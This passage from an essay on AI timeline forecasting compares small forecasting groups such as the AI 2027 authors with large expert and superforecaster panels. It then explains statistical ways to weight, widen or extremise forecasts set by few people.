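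LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, is much larger. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, think-tank researchers and people from industry. AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Another survey, in December 2024, had over 1,000.

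| Source | People | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch, April 2025 | 3 | AI does any coding task the best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 6 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 6 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
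| Metaculus, one question | 298 | AGI | 2039 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | About 58 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | About 277 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2,778 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 |

The LEAP head counts are from 2025, and the Metaculus figures are a snapshot of the question discussed in the section on copying.

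Different definitions explain some of the spread in these dates, but they make the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project look smaller than it is. LEAP's version of AGI only has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, on 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. That is easier than the AI Futures Project's standard of beating top experts at virtually everything, yet LEAP's date is some twenty years later.

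LEAP's median of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50 / 0.80). That is halfway between the experts' conditional 50% point, 2050, and their 75% point, 2065, so their unconditional median is about 2057. The AI Futures Project's dates, by contrast, are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down.

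### Large panels expected slower progress

None of these dates has arrived, but some of the same people also made forecasts that can now be checked. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd reports that AI solved one in September 2026.

The researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think a solution in 2026 was possible. If they thought a solution was equally likely in each year until it came, their median implied about a 4% chance of one within the first 21 months. The result could have been a rare surprise, but LEAP's panellists also underestimated progress on other tests of AI, which makes a general bias more likely.

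LEAP's experts did better on mathematics, though they faced an easier question: whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Their upper quartile was 81% and their lower quartile was 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), which give Brier scores of 0.04 and 0.49. An expert who said 81% might still have expected this to happen only in the 2030s, so a good score here is little evidence of having foreseen how fast AI would progress. Todd, a LEAP panellist since August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, which scores 0.86.

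Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. It had reached $100 billion by July.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon show one way a large panel can be too slow. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

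The panel's median forecast, a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months, implies a doubling about every seven months. METR had found the same rate for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, so the median is what one would expect from people who trusted that longer trend. Since 2024, however, the horizon had been doubling about every three and a half months, though METR had few data points for that period. A doubling every four months would have given 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6.

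Todd made a similar mistake on other questions. He writes that he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, he forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI had reached 40% a year before that deadline and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before then.

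Todd's comparison is itself biased towards finding forecasts too low, because he scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October. AI could already have passed a forecast by then, but no forecast for December could yet have proved too high. Todd's own median revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out to be too high. Questions about dates have the same problem. The bias hardly matters for FrontierMath, where 94% is far above 32%, but it could affect the overall count of forecasts that were too slow or too fast.

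Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he reports his own misses. Three of his five formal forecasts were within his stated ranges, and two were much too slow. He adds that most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### How the AI 2027 scenario has held up

Kokotajlo and colleagues erred in the other direction, expecting faster progress than occurred on most of what they predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and expressed actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

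In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates all coding by about the start of 2027, 1.75 years later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 1.75 / 0.65 = 2.7 years.

| Pace | AI automates all coding | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the scenario) | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

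These dates are based on a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, which moved their version of the bottom row to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual predictions varied widely around the overall pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, Kokotajlo and colleagues expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. They expected OpenAI's valuation to reach $500 billion in June 2025, but it took until October. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, far above the $38 billion they had expected for the largest AI company.

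The large panels did better than the scenario on revenue. The scenario's figure for September 2026 was about 40% too low. The superforecasters' $90 billion for the end of the year was also too low, but by July the shortfall was only a tenth. LEAP's panellists had an advantage because they answered later and had seen more of the growth.

The grade also depends on the averaging method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For the August grade they removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, which may explain part of the improvement since February. They also graded their own work, though they published the spreadsheet.

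A small team's mistake can change how accurate its forecast appears. The chart of coding time horizons that accompanied the scenario contained an error and didn't match any actual run of the model. Progress was 66% as fast as the curve on that chart, but 104% as fast as a typical run of the model at the scenario's speed.

Two of the larger misses had little to do with how capable AI became. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected public concern about AI to rise much more than it did in the survey they had picked. They also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen.

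When AI 2027 was published, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median forecasts were 2028 and 2031, respectively. The medians were later because the forecasts had a long tail of later dates. If progress continues at 75% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the scenario will have been somewhat early, Kokotajlo's median about right and Lifland's too late.

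### A pool of 421 people who did well

The large pool in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for 2025 did well, which suggests that something other than group size explains why five people were nearly right and a thousand were far off. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, scored the results in an article written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines that outperform humans at every task by 2030.

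| Quantity | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
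| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the median for revenue was about half the true figure. The revenue forecast was too low partly because its $4.7 billion starting point was out of date, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

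Luck probably helped the FrontierMath forecast. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the outcome before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The median of the two groups combined was 40%, and the result would have looked less impressive with either more or fewer early respondents.

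The respondents were less accurate on questions about AI risks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of cybersecurity risk from its models, 65% for the risk of models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time, but this is based on only three questions.

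About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. About 87% of these ranges contained the outcome for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the two benchmarks closest to AI research, but only 58% did for revenue. Respondents were therefore slightly underconfident when they had a measured trend to extend, and overconfident when they had to forecast how fast customers would pay for AI.

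The pool of 421 looks much more like the five people who wrote the scenario than like the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The pool and the five writers both expected fast progress, followed AI benchmarks closely, and were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. The five writers did better on revenue. There is little other sign that either group was more accurate, and the kind of people forecasting seems to have mattered more than their number.

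### Dates that move by years

A small group can also be right at one moment and wrong six months later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the years by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
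|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and April 2025, then moved back by four years by November. He has given several reasons for these changes. In 2022 he saw that he and the crowd had badly underestimated progress on two AI tests. In mid-2024 he moved from 2038 to 2035, as far as he remembers, partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. His agreement with Kokotajlo is therefore not fully independent evidence.

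Corrections to the group's own model caused much of the move to later dates in 2025. Within five weeks of the scenario's release, Lifland had revised both versions of the model in response to readers' feedback. The median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in one version and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. The team later found a bug in the code that had made the date about nine months too early. Evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down also pushed Lifland's median later.

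Lifland had allowed for mistakes like these. In April 2025, his overall median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, later than either version of the model predicted, with an 80% range from 2026 to after 2050. A four-year shift is small compared with that range, and looks large only to readers who saw just the median.

Newspapers made the changes look even larger. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had compared the most likely year given in 2025 with a median from the new model. The newspapers had also attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo, because the project's website displayed Lifland's by default. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years.

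The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. That bar is somewhat lower than the superhuman coder of 2025 and far below AGI, so the new date can't be added to the table.

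By August the forecast dates had moved slightly earlier again. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland were no closer to agreement, even though Kokotajlo's median for AI that beats top experts was less than two and a half years away. One of them replied that this was "increasingly causing me angst". The August update also made clear for the first time that the dates assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Some of the authors had already been assuming this, while others had not thought much about it.

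The largest change came in November, after METR estimated Anthropic's pace. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of an effect that large by November was less than 4%. All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo's date was the earliest of the six, and he gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

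Lifland and colleagues checked the new date with several simple methods. Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research gave a median of July or September 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The results agree fairly well, but most of the methods extend trends from the same recent period at the same few companies. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

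Mowshowitz looked at the same evidence and thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agreed with the direction of the change but worried that some people were overreacting. He also suggested that they should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described the pace of their internal work.

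Forecasts from large pools can move just as far. The 2047 date from the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 13 years earlier than the date from the survey a year before. So many people took part that chance differences in who answered can't explain much of that shift. LEAP has been steadier. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, its panellists twice rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Steadiness helps when the evidence is noisy, but in this period it probably also meant that the panel reacted too slowly to events.

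### Were the accurate groups picked out afterwards?

Many small groups publish forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones, and after a period of fast progress, those that gave the earliest dates will look skilled. If twenty groups each have an independent 10% chance of coming close by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If people then talk mainly about the groups that came close, small groups will seem more accurate than they are.

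This objection applies only partly to the AI Futures Project, because its scenario was famous before anyone could check it. Kokotajlo was also known for a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, said the essay read like a slightly garbled history of the years since. It also said that Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. A reader in April 2025 could therefore have had reasons to pick these two, but would still have had to choose between one forecaster's median of 2028 and the other's of 2031.

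FutureSearch offers a fairer test because its three forecasters answered in the same document and at the same time as Lifland and Jurkovic. FutureSearch predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in 2033, Lifland predicted 2030 and Jurkovic predicted 2028. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but if the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, FutureSearch's will have been the furthest off.

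Their disagreement came mostly from steps that were hard to measure. All three started from an AI that could do well on RE-Bench and estimated how many more months of progress each remaining step would take at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch estimated 18 months for getting AI to work without outside feedback, Lifland 6 and Jurkovic 3. For obstacles nobody had thought of, they allowed 15, 5.5 and 3 months respectively. On the step with the best data, the length of task AI can handle, FutureSearch gave the shortest estimate, at 13 months, compared with 18 for Lifland and 16 for Jurkovic.

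Sentinel's five forecasters probably also set their date too late, since they had moved it much earlier by November. So small groups have been wrong in both directions, and a reader who trusted them in general would have had to choose among dates several years apart.

People who make bold AI predictions have a poor record on deadlines. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. One of the five was right: that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. The site selects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to include more extreme ones, and counts a prediction that comes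 true a few months late as a miss. Todd gives a more favorable account of AI company leaders, finding that what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is still unresolved. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about a 6% chance, but credited the company for making a prediction that could be proved wrong.

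### Many questions, one bet

If a forecaster expects fast AI progress and gets ten questions right, those ten successes may be little more evidence of skill than one. AI scores on mathematics, programming and computer use tend to rise together, as Epoch AI notes of the benchmarks in its survey, perhaps because they all reflect the same general ability. Revenue is linked to these scores too, because better models attract more customers.

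The formula for the effective number of forecasters also applies to questions. If the surprises on ten questions have a correlation of 0.5, the ten provide about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent questions. If progress is either fast on everything or slow on everything, a person with no skill who always bets on fast progress has an even chance of getting all ten right.

Forecasts can be too high on some AI questions and too low on others. The survey's respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern about AI, but underestimated revenue and hacking skill. Raising every forecast would have made the first two less accurate. Kokotajlo and colleagues also underestimated revenue, but overestimated how much AI would be speeding up research by the end of 2025.

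Epoch AI also tested whether people who expected human-level AI soon were better at forecasting the next year's benchmark results. Respondents who expected it by 2030 had an average score of −0.014, compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later (higher is better). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Similarly, near-term accuracy in the Persuasion Tournament was not associated with any particular view of long-run risk.

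The verdict also depends on when the forecasts are judged. Wiblin (2026) describes how forecasts of transformative AI became much earlier at the start of 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then shifted later by even more in the second half of the year. In January 2026, the scenario looked like an overestimate, and its authors had just postponed their dates. By November, surveyed researchers' forecasts looked decades too late, and the same authors had returned to 2027. Both judgements covered less than two years of progress, so one fast or slow stretch could affect nearly every question at once.

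## How to discount or correct a number set by few people

A forecast set by few people can still be useful to a reader who knows how far to discount it. The reader can first count the forecasters and check how far any one of them moves the result. This takes a few minutes and sometimes shows that the number isn't worth correcting. Otherwise, the reader can combine it with a reference estimate, such as a base rate, a trend or another panel's forecast, and decide how much weight each deserves.

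### Find out who answered and when

The fewer the forecasters, the more of the result could be chance. How the organiser chose them is the best clue to the direction of any bias they share. If the publisher gives no head count, it is safest to assume there were only a handful.

The dates of the forecasts matter because people who answered before important news may no longer believe what they said. Most websites use a fixed rule to gradually reduce the weight of old forecasts. Hassoun helped develop a more flexible method, which searches a question's history for the moment when opinion last changed. Each forecast's weight is the probability that it came after that moment. If there is an 80% chance that opinion last changed in November and a 20% chance that it last changed in the spring, a forecast from October gets a weight of 0.2 and one from December gets a weight of 1.

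A reader can do a rough version by hand by counting only the forecasts made since the last big piece of news. That count is the pool size to use in the next steps.

### Leave each person out

Recalculating the aggregate while leaving out one forecaster at a time shows how much it depends on any one person. With Sentinel's five medians, this moved the headline date between mid-2030 and mid-2034.

The same check works for probabilities. Suppose five people give a catastrophe chances of 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their mean is 12.4%, but it falls to 5.5% without the last person. The median is 5%, and removing any one person raises it to 7.5% at most. A reader who sees only "12%, average of five forecasters" can't tell whether the five gave these answers, all said 12%, or split into one who said 62% and four who said zero.

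The reader can test the influence of a source in the same way as that of a person. If several forecasters rely on one measurement, the reader can ask what they would have forecast without it or with a different value. The AI Futures Project's move to 2027 relied heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, but Lifland and colleagues report that METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. The forecast is much more robust if it would still hold at a multiple of 1.3 than if it requires 2.

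The range produced by leaving people out is not a confidence interval, because it can't reveal a mistake they all made. But if leaving out one person changes the number by more than the reader can tolerate, the range is less misleading than the headline number.

### Look behind a market price

Suppose a market with 12 traders shows a 30% chance of an event, with a best bid of 24 cents and a best offer of 38. The range from 24% to 38% is a better summary than the midpoint, because people with moderate opinions often don't post offers in thin markets. Hassoun estimates their missing opinions by simulating which orders traders would post, but a reader without that software can use the full range.

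The price history shows whether the current price has lasted. If the price was 20% for a month and a single trade took it to 30% yesterday, the 30-day average is still 20.3%. A one-day push barely moves the average, but the average also reacts slowly to real news, so the reader has to look for a reason for the jump, for example by checking the same question on another website. If the price there has moved too, news is the likely cause, and if it hasn't, the jump may be one person's opinion. A few days at the same price don't confirm it, because small pushes on Manifold mostly lasted for weeks.

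### Choose a reference estimate

A good reference estimate concerns the same event under the same conditions and relies on different evidence. Few estimates meet all three requirements, and the choice of estimate can matter more than any later arithmetic. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project compared several forecast dates for human-level AI. One combination of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts gave an even chance by 2030, while the earliest date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047.

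The conditions a forecast assumes are easy to overlook. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk to AI if AI progresses rapidly, but roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Anyone checking a small group's forecast that assumes rapid progress needs to compare it with the figure for rapid progress.

The reference also needs checking. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. The same experts expected AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and going from there to eight hours takes only 1.2 doublings. A date of 2030 therefore implies at least 29 months per doubling, compared with seven months in METR's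 longer trend. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may not have compared their two answers. Starting from 1.5 hours in spring 2026, the seven-month trend reaches eight hours in autumn 2027. For this question, the trend seems the better reference.

AI systems are a cheap alternative where no panel exists. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that by May 2026 general-purpose models were approaching the accuracy of Metaculus's community prediction, though they were well short of its professional forecasters. Programs built for forecasting are more accurate. But an AI system that can search the web may find the number set by few people and copy it, so the reader should check which sources it used.

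### Work out the weights

Call the thin number x and the reference estimate r. Let v be the expected squared error of x, and τ² that of r. If x gets a weight of w, the combined estimate is wx + (1 − w)r. When the two errors are independent and average zero, its expected squared error is

w²v + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest where its slope, 2wv − 2(1 − w)τ², is zero, which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

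A weighted average of two estimates gives more weight to the more accurate one, or half to each if they are equally accurate. With three or more independent estimates, each gets a weight proportional to one divided by its expected squared error.

The weight doesn't need to be exact. If the right weight is 0.5 and a reader uses 0.7, the typical error of the combined estimate rises by only about 8%. Leaving out the weaker estimate would raise it by 41%.

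Probabilities are easier to combine as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). On that scale, the step from 1% to 2% is much larger than the step from 50% to 51%, which fits how much evidence each would take. In his early forecasts of benchmark scores, Todd didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so he expected the next rise from 10% to be much smaller than it was.

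Suppose the reference estimate for the event in the 12-trader market is 10%. The log-odds are −0.85 for the market and −2.20 for the reference. With equal weights, their average is −1.52, which converts to 18%. With a weight of 0.7 on the market, the average is −1.25, or 22%.

To choose between those weights, the reader needs a rough value for v, which can be estimated from the disagreement between similar markets. Before the Pentagon's declaration about Anthropic, Kalshi showed 37% and Polymarket 22%, a gap of 0.73 in log-odds. If two markets have independent errors of the same size, the squared gap between them is 2v on average. That gives v = 0.73²/2 = 0.27, or a typical error of 0.52. This estimate is better than a guess, but it comes from only one pair of markets, and their questions weren't quite identical.

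Suppose the reference has a typical error of 0.8, so its 10% could easily have been 5% or 20%. Then τ² is 0.64, and the market's weight is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.27) = 0.70. This weight ignores any bias that both markets share, which wouldn't affect the gap between them. Allowing for a shared bias of 0.6, about the difference between 19% and 30%, adds 0.36 to v and lowers the weight to about 0.5.

| What the reader believes about the market | Its typical error in log-odds | Its weight | Combined estimate |
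|---|---|---|---|
| As far off as the gap between exchanges suggests | 0.52 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Also has a shared bias of 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 18% |
| One trader probably set the price | 1.6 | 0.20 | 13% |

The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.5 in the first row, perhaps because the traders had read the reference estimate, the best weight on the market rises to 0.87. The combined estimate then has a typical error of 0.51, compared with 0.52 for the market alone, so a reference that shares the market's sources adds almost nothing.

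### Widen a date more than you move it

Dates need a different treatment, because the spread between forecasts also indicates how uncertain the answer is. In April 2026, the medians of Sentinel's five forecasters were roughly 4, 4, 5, 12 and 24 years away. Suppose each forecaster saw an 80% chance that the wait would be within a factor of 2.5 of their median. A forecaster with a four-year median would then put the 10th percentile at 1.6 years, or November 2027. The earliest 10th percentile that Sentinel reported was October 2027, so the assumption is reasonable at the early end.

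For each future year, the reader can average the probabilities that the five forecasters give for superintelligence arriving by then. The next table compares this average with the middle forecaster's view. The last row gives LEAP's experts a weight of 0.3. Their answers about AGI imply a 40% chance by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, and a smooth curve fills in the other years.

| Forecast | Even chance by | 80% range | Chance by the end of 2028 |
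|---|---|---|---|
| Middle forecaster alone | 2031 | 2028 to 2038 | 19% |
| All five, averaged | 2033 | 2028 to 2055 | 16% |
| All five, with a weight of 0.3 on LEAP's experts | About 2037 | 2028 to about 2080 | 11% |

Including the other four forecasters moves the central date by two years and the end of the range by 17. Adding the panel moves the central date by another four years and the end of the range by about 25. The range should probably be wider still, since at least one of Sentinel's forecasters gave a 90th percentile of "never", and LEAP's AGI is easier to reach than superintelligence.

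Averaging the probability curves makes sense when forecasters disagree because they have different theories of how AI will develop, and at most one theory can be right. Averaging only the median dates would hide that disagreement. A reader who doesn't want to do the calculation can keep the headline date and widen the range until it includes most of the individual medians.

### Why a small pool rarely justifies a bolder number

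Some statisticians recommend the opposite correction, called extremising, which pushes an aggregate towards 0% or 100%, whichever is closer. The usual method is to multiply the log-odds by a factor greater than 1.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can improve it. The first reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. If the right answer is 97%, random errors can fall much further below it than above it, so they pull the mean towards 50%. The median doesn't have this problem. The second reason applies to both means and medians. Each forecaster knows that they have only part of the evidence and stays cautious, but the group's combined evidence may justify much more confidence.

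*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates the second reason with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed one. Somebody picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. The two-headed coin was certain to land heads and the fair one had an even chance, so the odds are 2 to 1 that it is the two-headed coin, a probability of 2/3. If two people watched the same flip and both say 2/3, the best combined forecast is 2/3. If they watched separate flips of the same coin, and both landed heads, the odds are 4 to 1 and the best combined forecast is 4/5. Both people say 2/3 in either case, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether to extremise.

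Satopää and colleagues then derive the right amount for a simple case, in which N well-calibrated forecasters each hold a share δ of the relevant information, and any two of them have a fraction λ of theirs in common. On a scale similar to log-odds, the multiplier is

γ × √(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

The formula for γ has the same form as the one for the effective number of forecasters, but it uses shared information instead of correlated errors. The table applies the γ formula to five people who each hold a tenth of the information and whose aggregate forecast is 30%.

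| Information that any two people have in common | Multiplier | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 0.02% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 28% |

Forecasters who read the same reports and talk every week probably belong near the bottom of this table. The model also assumes that each forecaster is well calibrated, which nobody can check on questions about superintelligence or extinction. Satopää and colleagues note that forecasts from teams of superforecasters, who are well informed and work together, often need little or no extremising.

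The evidence for extremizing comes from large, varied crowds on geopolitical questions. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 events, and their one-parameter method beat several common ways of combining them. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* puts the best multiplier in that research between about 1.2 and 3.9, and lists the need to choose this extra number as a drawback. At 1.2, a forecast of 30% becomes 27%, and at 3.9 it becomes 4%. An organiser with hundreds of resolved questions can find the multiplier that works best, but a newsletter's only forecast of superintelligence provides no past results for fitting one.

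Extremising can also push a forecast in the wrong direction. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out that forecasts should be pushed away from the prior probability, meaning the forecast before anyone looked at the evidence, which need not be 50%. Suppose the prior for some disaster is 1%, and a panel that has studied the evidence says 4%. With a multiplier of 1.5, pushing away from 50% lowers the forecast to 0.8%, while pushing away from 1% raises it to 8%. When people disagree about the prior as much as they do on AI risk, it is better not to extremise a small pool.

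### How Epoch AI weighted rival forecasts

In a review by Epoch AI, eight of its staff rated how far they trusted five judgement-based forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive. The organisation averaged their ratings to weight the forecasts.

| Forecast | People | Weight | Median date | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 8 | 0.40 | 2043 | 60% |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | 314 | 0.23 | 2039 | 63% |
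| Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher | 1 | 0.17 | 2040 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI timelines | 1 | 0.12 | 2060 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 738 | 0.08 | 2059 | 40% |

Epoch AI's staff cared far more about who the forecasters were than about how many there were. Per person, Samotsvety's members got about 70 times the weight of Metaculus forecasters and over 400 times the weight of surveyed researchers. Epoch AI explains that its staff knew and trusted the track records of Samotsvety and Metaculus. Only 17% of the invited researchers had answered the survey, and the staff disagreed about how good its method was.

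If the five sources' errors were independent, these weights would be right provided that Metaculus's typical error was 1.3 times Samotsvety's and the survey's was 2.2 times Samotsvety's. But the sources overlap. Cotra based her dates on a model she had published earlier, and Karnofsky drew on several published models, including hers. In any case, the staff were rating how likely each source was to be well calibrated, not estimating these ratios.

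The weights also come from only eight people, and individual staff members gave Metaculus anything from 0.14 to 0.40. But leaving out any one person keeps its average weight between 0.21 and 0.25. The combined forecast is even less sensitive to who set the weights. Epoch AI averaged the log-odds and got a 57% chance of advanced AI by 2050. Using any single staff member's weights gives between 54% and 59%, because the most trusted sources agreed with one another.

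The staff also weighted five mathematical models, whose estimates differed much more. One person's weights give a 16% chance by 2050 and another's give 41%. Epoch AI warns that the averaging method matters even more than the weights. It averaged the models' probabilities directly, since each model started from different assumptions, and got a median of 2089, compared with 2045 for the judgement-based forecasts. So weights are worth arguing about only when the estimates are far apart, and in that case the reader should show the separate estimates too.

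### When the large panel is the one that is wrong

Pulling bold forecasts towards those of large panels would often have made them worse in 2025. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was much too low, but most LEAP panellists' forecasts were lower still, so moving his number towards theirs would have increased its error. The panel's forecasts were also too low on less technical questions. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

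In mathematics, the starkest case, the median researcher expected a famous open problem to remain unsolved until about 2054. Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress, but the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Averaging Schmidt's forecast with those of a thousand researchers would have given it almost no weight.

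The Sentinel example has the same problem. Each step in the table of dates lowered the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2028, from 19% to 16% and then to 11%. Seven months later, Sentinel's own central date was about 2028.

This is a serious objection to using panel size as a measure of accuracy, but the weighting formula doesn't use it that way. A panel whose forecasts have been too slow has a large τ², whatever its size. If the reference in the market example had a typical error of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the market's weight would rise from 0.70 to 0.84, and the combined estimate from 22% to 26%. If the direction of a panel's bias is known, the reader can also correct the panel's number before using it, or replace it with a measured trend.

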